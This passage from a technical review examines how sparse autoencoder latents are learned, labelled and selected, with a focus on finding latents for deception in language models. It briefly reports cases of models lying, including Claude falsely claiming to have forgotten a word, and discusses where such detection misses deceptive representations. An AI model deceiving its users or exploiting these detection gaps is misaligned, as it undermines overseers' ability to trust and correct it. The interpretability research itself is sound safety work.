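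Some unshared latents have a clear meaning. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for how well it identified the text that activates the latent, compared with an average of 0.72 across the dictionary. The best available match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, and the rarest latents tended to be unshared, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

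Agreement was higher for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found that narrower ReLU SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with greater width. Widening an SAE to capture rare concepts therefore makes the resulting list of latents depend more on chance.

Two SAEs can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still learn different latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was already close to the reference's, but only 2% of latents had a close match in the reference. That share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens.

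Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between trained dictionaries to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can settle. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents as the data grows, provided that training finds the lowest loss and that only one dictionary achieves it (ignoring the order of the latents). If several dictionaries achieve the lowest loss, more data will not make training converge on one of them. This could easily happen with curved features. For example, if a dictionary divides a circle into eight arcs, rotating all eight by the same amount gives another dictionary with the same loss.

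Other work makes the disagreement look less serious. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that different SAEs' latents span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Training with different seeds may often produce different axes for the same space. These findings are less reassuring for safety work than for understanding what the model does on average, because a latent for a rare hazard would also contribute little on average.

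### The unexplained residue

The latents also leave part of each activation unexplained, up to 35% of the variance in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues' stitching shows that some of this error in narrow dictionaries comes from missing latents, since adding them reduces it. But according to Chanin and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that not all of the error, sometimes called the dark matter of SAEs, breaks down into linear parts. An SAE's output is a sum of fixed directions, so adding more latents may never capture the rest efficiently.

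The residue also matters when an investigator switches latents off. Chanin and colleagues added this reconstruction error back to the SAE's output so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's behaviour. Setting a latent to zero then removes only that latent's contribution and leaves the residue in place. If part of the model's representation of deception lies in the residue, that part remains even after the investigator sets every deception latent to zero.

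### Matryoshka and tree SAEs

Two newer designs are meant to keep specific latents from firing in place of general ones. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in 2025. It consists of nested dictionaries, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. Training minimizes the sum of their reconstruction errors, so the smallest dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

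Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the deception latent from the earlier example, and the fraud latent appears only in a larger one. If the deception latent doesn't activate on fraud tokens, the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct any of u + v, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. With λ at 0.1, full absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.06 on each fraud token but increase the error by 1. This protection against absorption depends on which dictionaries contain the latents. If the smallest dictionary contains both or neither, its error doesn't push training to keep the deception latent active in this way.

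*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Its SAE has several levels, and a latent above the first level can have a parent at a lower level, in which case it fires only when the parent does. If the deception latent is the parent of the fraud latent, the fraud latent cannot fire without it, which rules out full absorption between them. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first level must reconstruct the activations on its own, the first two levels must do so together, and so on. Every few thousand training steps, latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens move to parents that have few children relative to the total error remaining on their tokens.

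Cao and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, a tree SAE and a plain TopK SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents each and an L0 between 32 and 80. The Matryoshka SAE had up to four nested dictionaries, with 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576 latents, and the tree SAE's levels matched those sizes. Both had less splitting and absorption than the TopK SAE and merged fewer independent features, with the Matryoshka SAE merging slightly fewer than the tree SAE. The tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the other two. At 6,144 latents, it also had less splitting and absorption than the Matryoshka SAE, but at 49,152 the two were about equal.

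Another hierarchical design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, gave the best reconstructions of all but did worse than the TopK SAE on splitting and absorption. An investigator who chooses a dictionary by its reconstruction error could therefore end up with one whose general latents fail to fire on more of the inputs they should cover.

These designs also have drawbacks. In the four-level Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 80, about 56 of the latents active on an average token came from the smallest dictionary, leaving about 24 places for the other 23,040 latents. Cao and colleagues set almost the same split for the tree. This probably means that fewer specific latents can be active on each token, and those are often the ones an investigator wants. The tree also has more dead latents than the other designs. In one test, moving dead latents to new parents cut the proportion of dead latents at one level from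 8% to almost zero. But for the main comparison, Cao and colleagues applied the extra loss term that revives dead latents to the first level only, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

The tree can also join unrelated concepts. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly on political words. A test based only on which latents fire together would make it the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". The tree's loss discourages such pairs because parent and child must help rebuild the same activation, but some remain. A poor parent is particularly harmful because its children can fire only when it does. If the deception latent doesn't fire on an unusual fraud, the fraud latent can't fire either.

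Most of this evidence comes from one layer of a small model released in 2019. The developer of a hierarchical dictionary still chooses the number of levels and their sizes, so it is no more canonical than a flat one.

### Searching for a set of latents

An investigator worried about deception is therefore looking for a set of latents, and which latents belong to it depends on the dictionary. In a narrow dictionary, the set might be a single broad latent. In a wide one, it might include a general latent with gaps, the specific latents that fill those gaps, and several latents that combine deception with a subject or setting. The texts that activate an absorbing latent may not show that it belongs to the set. For example, the texts that activate the "short" latent in Gemma are about the word "short", and only a comparison with the probe showed that the latent also represented the word's first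 letter.

The same comparison could work for a safety concern such as deception. An investigator would collect labelled examples of several kinds of deception, find those on which the general deception latent does not fire, and check which other latents fire on them and affect the output. The investigator would need to measure the detection rate for each kind separately, because the general latent could detect 80% of all the examples but none of the fraud.

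A selection made in one dictionary may not carry over to another. Suppose an investigator selects five latents in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, and the developer then retrains the dictionary with a new seed. If each latent has a 30% chance of a close match in the new dictionary, as in Paulo and Belrose's test, an average of 1.5 of the five will have a match. If the chances are independent, all five will match only about once in 400 attempts. The new dictionary may still represent the same information with other latents, but the old selection doesn't identify them. The investigator can reuse the labelled examples but has to repeat the selection.

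## Labelling latents automatically and searching the labels

Researchers can find latents relevant to a safety concern by describing every latent in words and searching the descriptions. Writing millions of descriptions by hand is impractical, so they have a language model do it, a method usually called automated labelling. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs and estimated what each step costs.

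### Writing a label

The first step is to run a large sample of text through the language model and its SAE and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% of latents per layer never fired on this sample, and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. Collecting 40 examples of a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens, about the limit for Anthropic's widest dictionary, would take roughly 480 million tokens.

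The software then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires, marks the tokens the latent fires on and lists how strongly. A language model called the explainer reads the passages and writes a short description. For example, one latent fired on phrases such as "will return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

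An explainer shown only the passages with the strongest activations tends to produce a narrow label that doesn't fit the weaker ones. Including passages from every level of activation strength sometimes produces a label too broad to mean much. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger explainer than Llama, scored about the same as Llama's, and both were similar to a person's.

### Scoring a label

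Researchers can test a label by checking how well it predicts where the latent fires in further passages. In the original test, called simulation, a scoring model uses the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. *Embedding* scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, and checks whether passages that activate the latent are closer to the label than passages that don't.

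These tests catch different faults. If a latent fires on "the" only in legal contracts, the label "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token, but badly on detection, because almost every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59 and embedding at 0.32.

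The table gives their cost estimates for testing each label on 100 passages.

| Test | Tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 20,000 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 105,000 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 544,000 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

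All of these tests concern what makes a latent fire, but some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues tried labelling latents by their effect on the output and found that this worked slightly better for latents with low fuzzing scores.

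### The cost of labelling a whole dictionary

Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels for a million latents would cost $200, whereas testing those labels with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $12,600 with Llama.

If each latent takes 5,000 tokens, labelling the 12 million live latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary would take 60 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost $60,000. The scoring costs in the table imply about 34 cents per million tokens for Llama and $3.10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. At those prices, labelling the whole dictionary would cost roughly $20,000 with Llama and $190,000 with Claude.

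But 5,000 tokens would cover only one description and about 20 test passages. With so few passages, a label that is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%. Testing every label on 100 passages with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $150,000 with Llama and $1.4 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulating one token at a time with Claude would cost $26 million. A large company can afford the cheaper options, but it would have to pay again after retraining the dictionary, since many of the latents would change.

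### Why a wrong label can score well

Gao and colleagues cite a unit that Bills and colleagues had found, which fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score, although it also covers every other use of the word.

A label's *recall* is the share it correctly predicts among passages that activate the latent. Its *precision* is the share that activate the latent among passages it predicts. Suppose a latent fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", and 50 out of 1,000 passages containing "stop" include one of those phrases. The label "stop" predicts that the latent will fire on all 1,000 passages. These include all 50 on which it does fire, so the label's recall is 100%, but its precision is only 5%.

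A test can miss those 950. If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, a random passage of 32 tokens has about a 0.3% chance of containing it. In a test with 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, usually none of the random ones would contain "stop", so the label would score close to 100%. If the 100 non-activating passages all contained "stop", the label would score 50%, no better than guessing.

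Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a label matched the text on which a latent fired. The label "Stop" would probably also score 3, because the test includes only text on which the latent fires.

The problem gets worse as latents get narrower. A wider dictionary might have a latent that fires only on "can't stop laughing", which appears in one of the 1,000 passages. The precision of the label "stop" then falls to 0.1%, but its recall is still 100% and its score on the test with random passages barely changes. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for wider dictionaries score higher on average, so an investigator could conclude that the labels are improving while they become less useful for distinguishing latents.

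*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) looked for this problem in five latents with coffee-related labels. The researchers chose words to fit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for "references to cafes and coffee culture". If the labels were accurate, each latent should have fired most strongly on its own words, but the researchers could not tell the five apart this way. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites work by McCann showing that a label that predicts one latent's activations may also fit unrelated latents. It argues that a description needs testing against neighbouring latents.

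High automated interpretability scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Measuring a label's precision directly requires checking it on a lot of text where the latent doesn't fire, which Gao and colleagues found extremely expensive with GPT-4. They experimented with labels consisting of word patterns with gaps, which ordinary software can match. To build one, their program takes a passage that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which tokens in that ending can change without stopping the activation. One latent's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. This kind of label could express a phrase such as "can't stop"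 very well, but not a concept such as deception.

### Latents that miss matching text

Even when a label accurately describes the passages that activate a latent, the latent may not fire on other text that fits the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fires, without the latent's label, had it write ten similar ones and counted how many activated the latent. In early trials, adding the label made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

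They applied the test to a dictionary of about 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the generated passages were a fair test, people compared some that had failed to activate the latent with the original examples. They judged 79% indistinguishable, about the same as for passages that did activate the latent (83%).

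Only about 6% of the well-labelled latents failed on half or more of the passages, but Tian and colleagues left most of the dictionary out of the test. They excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the widest dictionaries, so rare latents, which may matter most for safety, were largely untested. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider.

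For an investigator, a latent labelled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests. Absorption is one possible reason.

### Revising labels

Newer methods search for counterexamples to a label and then improve it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on sentences that do not activate the latent but closely resemble ones that do. For the "stop" latent, these would include sentences such as "the bus will stop here", which a random sample would usually miss.

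In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) have GPT-5 propose four explanations for a latent. GPT-5 then writes new text to test each explanation, measures whether the latent fires, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. In a dictionary for Qwen3-4B, the public label for one latent described English negative contractions with "n't". The latent did not fire on "won't" or "don't", and the revised label covered only "can't". An investigator using the original label would have expected the latent to fire on far more text than it does.

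Han and colleagues compared their labels with ones from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their labels, for 120 latents in three models. They measured how reliably text written from a label activated the latent. At layer 23 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.12 and the new labels scored 0.67. This test gives the new method an advantage, because the method uses much the same test to decide which explanations to keep. Gains in predicting activations on held-out text were smaller. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.68 at the same layer and stayed at 0.65 at one layer of Qwen3-4B.

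Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also revise labels in a loop, using 12 passages that should activate the latent and 12 matched passages that should not. One latent's original label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The revised label added that the text was informal French, so a search for "French" would find the latent only under the revised label.

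They ranked the original label against the revised ones on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of revision, because each latent had up to four revised labels. If a latent had four revisions and all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance.

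Some individual corrections are more convincing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a latent that Neuronpedia described as responding to web development instructions. Text written to match that label did not activate it, but text about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. Another latent, labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs, turned out to fire on the word "Hates" in film titles.

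Labels for abstract behaviour can fail in the same way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used a language model to look for evidence against the claim that certain latents represent reasoning. The model generated text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the latents, and it paraphrased reasoning so that they stopped firing. The results suggest that such latents often respond to surface cues that tend to accompany reasoning. A latent labelled "deception" might likewise respond to words common in stories about liars.

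A more uniform vocabulary might make labels easier to search. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a structured notation. The structured labels were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, so two latents for the same concept are more likely to get matching labels.

### Labels from weights

Another approach describes a latent from the model's weights, without collecting text that activates it. The model has an output vector for each token, and it gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction to the final residual stream. Comparing a latent's decoder direction with these vectors therefore shows which tokens the latent directly promotes. Comparing its encoder vector with the model's input vectors for each token shows which tokens are likely to activate it.

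In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) list the ten tokens that each latent promotes most. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, these include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They count a latent as having a clear meaning if its top tokens have similar spellings and vectors and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in the two Gemma 2 models met these criteria.

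That share depends heavily on where Liu and Deng set the cut-offs. They set each one at the median of its measure at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, 12.5% of latents would pass if the three measures were unrelated, and 50% would pass if they always agreed. The ablation results are firmer. In 88% to 100% of pairs, zeroing a latent that passed changed the score of its top token more than zeroing a comparable latent that failed.

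In the Gemma models, the share that passed was lowest in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find the most abstract features. The method also finds only direct effects on particular tokens. It could identify a latent that promotes "lie" and "lying", but a latent that makes the model mislead people without using such words would probably have no clear list of promoted tokens.

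Two labelling methods start from a latent's weights. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model's later layers to write a label from a latent's decoder direction. This works for latents the model was not trained on and for separately trained dictionaries, so relabelling after retraining could take much less work. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model to write text that activates a latent, given its encoder vector. This could help when a latent has few natural examples. But the method failed to activate 11% of 512 test latents, rarer latents were harder to activate, and the resulting labels were worse than those from real text.

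### Searching and mapping the labels

An investigator can search the labels by keyword or by meaning. A keyword search for "deception" finds only labels that contain the word. An embedding search turns the query and every label into vectors and ranks the labels by cosine similarity, so it can also find a label such as "lying to a partner". Neuronpedia stores labels alongside examples of the text that activates each latent. Paulo and colleagues released labels there for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

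When a model has many SAEs, the investigator must also decide which to search. *ConceptViz* (2025) compares the query with the labels from all of them and ranks the SAEs by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels each contains. Inaccurate labels make this ranking less reliable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how models use software tools, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions to cross-check its own labels, not as ground truth.

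A search also requires the investigator to know what to ask for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, offer a map to browse instead. They labelled 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, and placed latents with similar labels close together. The top level of the map shows only selected latents, called landmarks. Choosing a landmark opens a more detailed map of the latents around it. One landmark, for symbols, opened a map of 20 latents, grouped into programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators.

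Small or isolated groups may point to rare concepts that nobody would think to search for. However, the map's layout is based on the text of the labels, so a mislabelled latent ends up in the wrong place. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrate the map on a few examples but don't measure whether it helps people find more latents than a search does.

### Searching for deception

A search for "deception" mostly returns latents that activate on text about deception, such as fiction and reports of fraud. DeLeeuw and colleagues used this kind of search to choose more than 100 latents to steer, but steering them did not stop the lying in their game. The labels did not show which of these latents, if any, affected the lying.

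The search also misses latents whose labels describe only a surface form. An explainer would probably label the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B as "the word 'short'", which doesn't mention its link to the letter S. Similarly, a latent that has absorbed part of a deception feature might have a label about invoices or discount codes.

In their second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for latents whose average activation differed most between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. For the 8B model, the top latents had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A search for "deception" would be unlikely to return either, so an investigator who relied on labels would probably not have tested them. These latents may reflect the wording of the prompts or the format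 of a trade order, so they are not necessarily evidence of deceit.

No published study appears to measure what share of the relevant latents a label search recovers. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested only latents that the search returned, which gives little information about how many it missed. Measuring this would require a list of relevant latents that doesn't depend on the labels. For latents that track a word's first letter, researchers could build the list with a probe and ablation, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", and count how many of those latents a search for "words starting with S" returns. For deception, building the list would require labelled examples of deceptive and honest behaviour, which researchers could also use to find the latents that differ between the two directly, without relying on the latents' labels.

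## Selecting latents by comparing prompts

An investigator can search for latents without using labels by running a *contrast set*, a group of prompts with and without the concern, through the model and comparing which latents fire. Templeton and colleagues found latents of interest in Claude 3 Sonnet mainly by using targeted prompts, and used automatic labels to see quickly what each one might represent. Several later studies select latents with formal scores instead of the simple filters Templeton and colleagues used.

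### From one prompt to many

In the simplest search, the investigator picks one token in a single prompt and sorts the latents active on it by strength. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent in Anthropic's widest dictionary was for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so a person can read the whole list.

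Often the top of the list is about punctuation, syntax or particular words. To get past these, Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts, some of which they had Claude write. The full procedure is:

1. Write positive prompts that contain the concern, and negative prompts that resemble them but lack it.
2. Record every latent's activation on each prompt.
3. Keep the latents that fire on all of the positive prompts and none of the negative ones.
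4. Read the text that most activates each remaining latent.
5. Look up the latents whose decoder directions are closest to those of the good ones.

Negative prompts were especially useful with images, because some latents fire strongly on almost any picture. To find latents for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers removed those that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift.

Comparing prompts removes irrelevant latents only if the negative prompts also activate them. In one search, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and removed the latents that also fired on "What is the weather today?". The strongest remaining latents included ones for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, for ghosts and souls, and for insincere answers such as "I'm fine". Latents for quotation marks, negation and service work also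 remained. All four questions about Sonnet address "you" and the weather question does not, so some of these latents may respond to any question put to a conversation partner. A negative prompt that also addresses "you", such as "Where do you keep the spoons?", would have been better. Templeton and colleagues also caution that a latent for dangerous AI might fire because the model is about to explain that it is harmless.

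Requiring a latent to fire on *every* positive prompt also excludes relevant latents. If absorption makes a general latent miss 20% of cases, it has a 51% chance of firing on all of three positive prompts, 11% with ten, and 3% with sixteen.

### Nearest neighbours

The search by decoder direction can recover some of what the filter loses. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity and found that nearby latents usually have related meanings. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, ones for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and ones for tourist attractions in other countries are further still. When a wide dictionary splits one concept into a dozen latents, finding one should therefore lead to many of the others.

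Searching a latent's nearest neighbours works less well for absorbed features. In Gemma 2 2B, the "short" latent points in a direction only slightly similar to that of the main latent for words starting with S, so an investigator searching the main latent's nearest neighbours would probably miss it.

### The insecure-code latent

To find latents related to vulnerable code, Templeton and colleagues used a linear classifier instead of the filter. They took a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, adapted from Anthropic's earlier work on models with hidden backdoors, and recorded how strongly each latent in their smallest dictionary fired on each example. They then fitted the classifier, which gives each latent a weight and predicts from the weighted sum whether the code is vulnerable. Latents with large weights are candidates, and this search led them to one that fires on security vulnerabilities.

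The fit alone would be weak evidence. The dictionary has about a million latents, and a linear classifier with far more inputs than examples can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if the groups are random. The researchers do not report the dataset's size or the classifier's accuracy.

Their follow-up tests are more convincing. The latent fired on abstract discussion of vulnerabilities as well as on vulnerable code, and on images of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE's training data contained no images. A latent for some quirk of the code samples would be unlikely to fire on all of these. They also set the latent to five times its highest observed value while the model wrote a short C program that copies a string. Without this intervention, Claude reserved enough memory for the copy and released it afterwards, but with it, Claude reserved one byte too few, which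 causes a buffer overflow, and never released the memory.

### The internal-conflict latent

Templeton and colleagues found the latent for internal conflict using a single prompt and no negative examples. They asked Sonnet to forget a word because this request reliably produced an untrue answer, and they noticed the latent among those active just before Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten the word. Raising the latent's activation made Sonnet tell the truth, as did raising the activation of a different latent for openness and honesty.

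Templeton and colleagues note that they might not have predicted that the conflict latent would be involved. Without that prediction, they would have had no reason to write a contrast set about dilemmas. The latent's nearest neighbours concern trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt, not dishonesty.

But one prompt cannot show what the latent was responding to. It may have been active because the model was about to say something untrue, because the request was impossible, or because telling the model a word and then telling it to forget the word is a little contradictory. Comparing the prompt with impossible requests that Sonnet openly declines would help distinguish these explanations. The steering result also makes the latent an odd choice for a lie detector, because the latent was already active when the model gave a false answer, and increasing its activation led to a true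 one.

### Scoring rules

With more than a handful of prompts, an investigator can score every latent instead of keeping or discarding it. Scoring first requires reducing each latent's activations on a prompt to a single number, aᵢ(x). This can be its activation on the last token or, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, its highest activation on any token. The maximum can detect a concept anywhere in the prompt, but a single irrelevant word can determine its value.

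The simplest score is the difference between the latent's mean activation on positive and negative prompts, which DeLeeuw and colleagues used in their insider-trading experiment:

Dᵢ = mean⁺(aᵢ) − mean⁻(aᵢ)

Another is the difference in firing rate:

Rᵢ = share⁺(aᵢ > 0) − share⁻(aᵢ > 0)

Cohen's d, the main score in the study of reasoning latents, divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation sᵢ, a measure of how much the latent varies within each group:

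dᵢ = Dᵢ / sᵢ

A one-latent logistic probe turns the latent's activation into a probability that the prompt is positive:

pᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w aᵢ(x) − b))

Training sets w and b to minimise the average log loss, which is −ln pᵢ(x) for a positive prompt and −ln(1 − pᵢ(x)) for a negative one. The best latent is the one with the lowest loss. A sparse multi-latent probe replaces w aᵢ(x) with a weighted sum over many latents and adds λ Σ|wᵢ| to the loss so that most weights become zero.

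These rules can disagree completely. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Latent A fires at strength 1 on 60 positive prompts and on no negative ones. Latent B fires at strength 100 on two positive prompts and on no others. Latent C fires on every prompt, at 5.8 or 6.2 on positive prompts and at 4.8 or 5.2 on negative ones, with each value equally common.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
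| Difference in mean activation | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference in firing rate | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cohen's d | 1.7 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Log loss of a one-latent probe | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The difference in means ranks B first because of two prompts, although B barely separates the groups (guessing gives a log loss of 0.69). The firing rate ranks A first and C last, even though C separates the prompts perfectly. Cohen's d and the probe rank C first. C might be a general latent that is always somewhat active and whose activation rises slightly with the concern. A filter that keeps only latents active on one group and silent on the other would always discard such a latent.

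Scoring latents one at a time also favours duplicates. Suppose two latents both fire on the same 80% of deceptive prompts, and a third fires only on the remaining 20%, which involve fraud. The single-latent scores would all rank the two duplicates first. A multi-latent probe limited to two latents would choose one duplicate and the fraud latent, because together they cover all the deceptive prompts. The probe is therefore better suited to concepts affected by latent splitting or absorption, but its choice between the duplicates is nearly arbitrary.

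Mutual information measures how much information a latent's activation gives about whether a prompt is positive, and the relation need not be linear or a threshold. It does not show whether the latent is more active on positive or negative prompts, so *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) gives it the sign of the difference in means.

The choice of rule may matter less for the strongest latents. The study of reasoning latents found consistent results with three rules: Cohen's d, a ratio of firing frequencies, and the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

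### False positives among millions of latents

Anthropic's widest dictionary has 12 million live latents. If none of them were related to a concern, testing each one at the usual 5% level would give about 600,000 false positives. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a latent passes only if its result had less than about a 4 in a billion chance of arising by luck. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole dictionary to at most 5%.

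A permutation test gives the probability for each latent. If the latent is unrelated to the concern, the labels "positive" and "negative" are effectively random. With 15 prompts of each kind, there are about 155 million ways to assign the labels, and only one puts the 15 highest activations on the positive side. Perfect separation therefore has a probability of 6.4 in a billion, which is not low enough. With 16 of each, there are about 601 million ways, and the probability falls to 1.7 in a billion, which is low enough. So even a latent that separates the prompts perfectly needs at least 16 of each kind to pass. A latent that fires on 20 of 25 positive prompts and none of 25 negative ones also passes.

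The 600,000 is a worst case, because most latents are inactive on every prompt and so can't differ between the groups. Suppose the strict filter is used with eight prompts of each kind, and 300 latents are active on the token examined in each prompt. That makes 4,800 activations, so at most 600 latents can fire on exactly eight prompts. For each, the chance that those eight are the positive ones is 1 in 12,870. The expected number of false positives is then below 0.05, with half as many prompts. By the same reasoning, with four positive prompts and one negative, as in the questions to Sonnet about itself, up to 75 latents could pass by chance.

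Testing a shortlist on new prompts also takes little work. An investigator can choose 100 latents by any rule, then write fresh prompts for a permutation test. The corrected threshold for 100 latents is 1 in 2,000, and a latent that separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly can meet it with seven new prompts of each kind. The new prompts have to be independent. If Claude writes them all in one go, they may share phrasing, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of prompts.

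Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control the *share* of false positives in a selection instead. The method, called knockoffs, gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but is made without looking at the labels. Enkhbayar fitted a sparse logistic probe to latents and copies together, and scored each latent by

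Wᵢ = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

For an irrelevant latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones lie above t. The rule picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and selects every latent with W of at least t. On average over many repetitions, no more than 10% of the selected latents should then be irrelevant.

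Enkhbayar applied this to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a very small model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method needs more examples than latents, so he first kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of these. The guarantee depends on the copies being realistic, but he built them as if the latents followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which fits poorly because an SAE latent is usually zero on most inputs and positive on a few. Filtering by average activation would also remove most rare latents, where a safety concern is likely to be. The test can also reject a latent that merely duplicates another, so the 383 rejected latents are not necessarily noise, as Enkhbayar suggests they are.

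Of the rules described here, only the corrected tests and knockoffs limit false positives, each under its own assumptions. Filtering with a few prompts doesn't, nor does taking the top 100 latents by any score. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) keeps latents selected in at least 40 of 100 simulations. This removes latents selected by chance in a single sample, but the cut-off of 40 isn't tied to any stated error rate.

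### Confounds

All of these guarantees protect only against differences that arise by chance. They do not help when the positive prompts share something besides the concern, such as a warm tone, bullet points or a language. A latent for this shared property really does activate differently between the groups, and a larger sample only makes the difference more certain.

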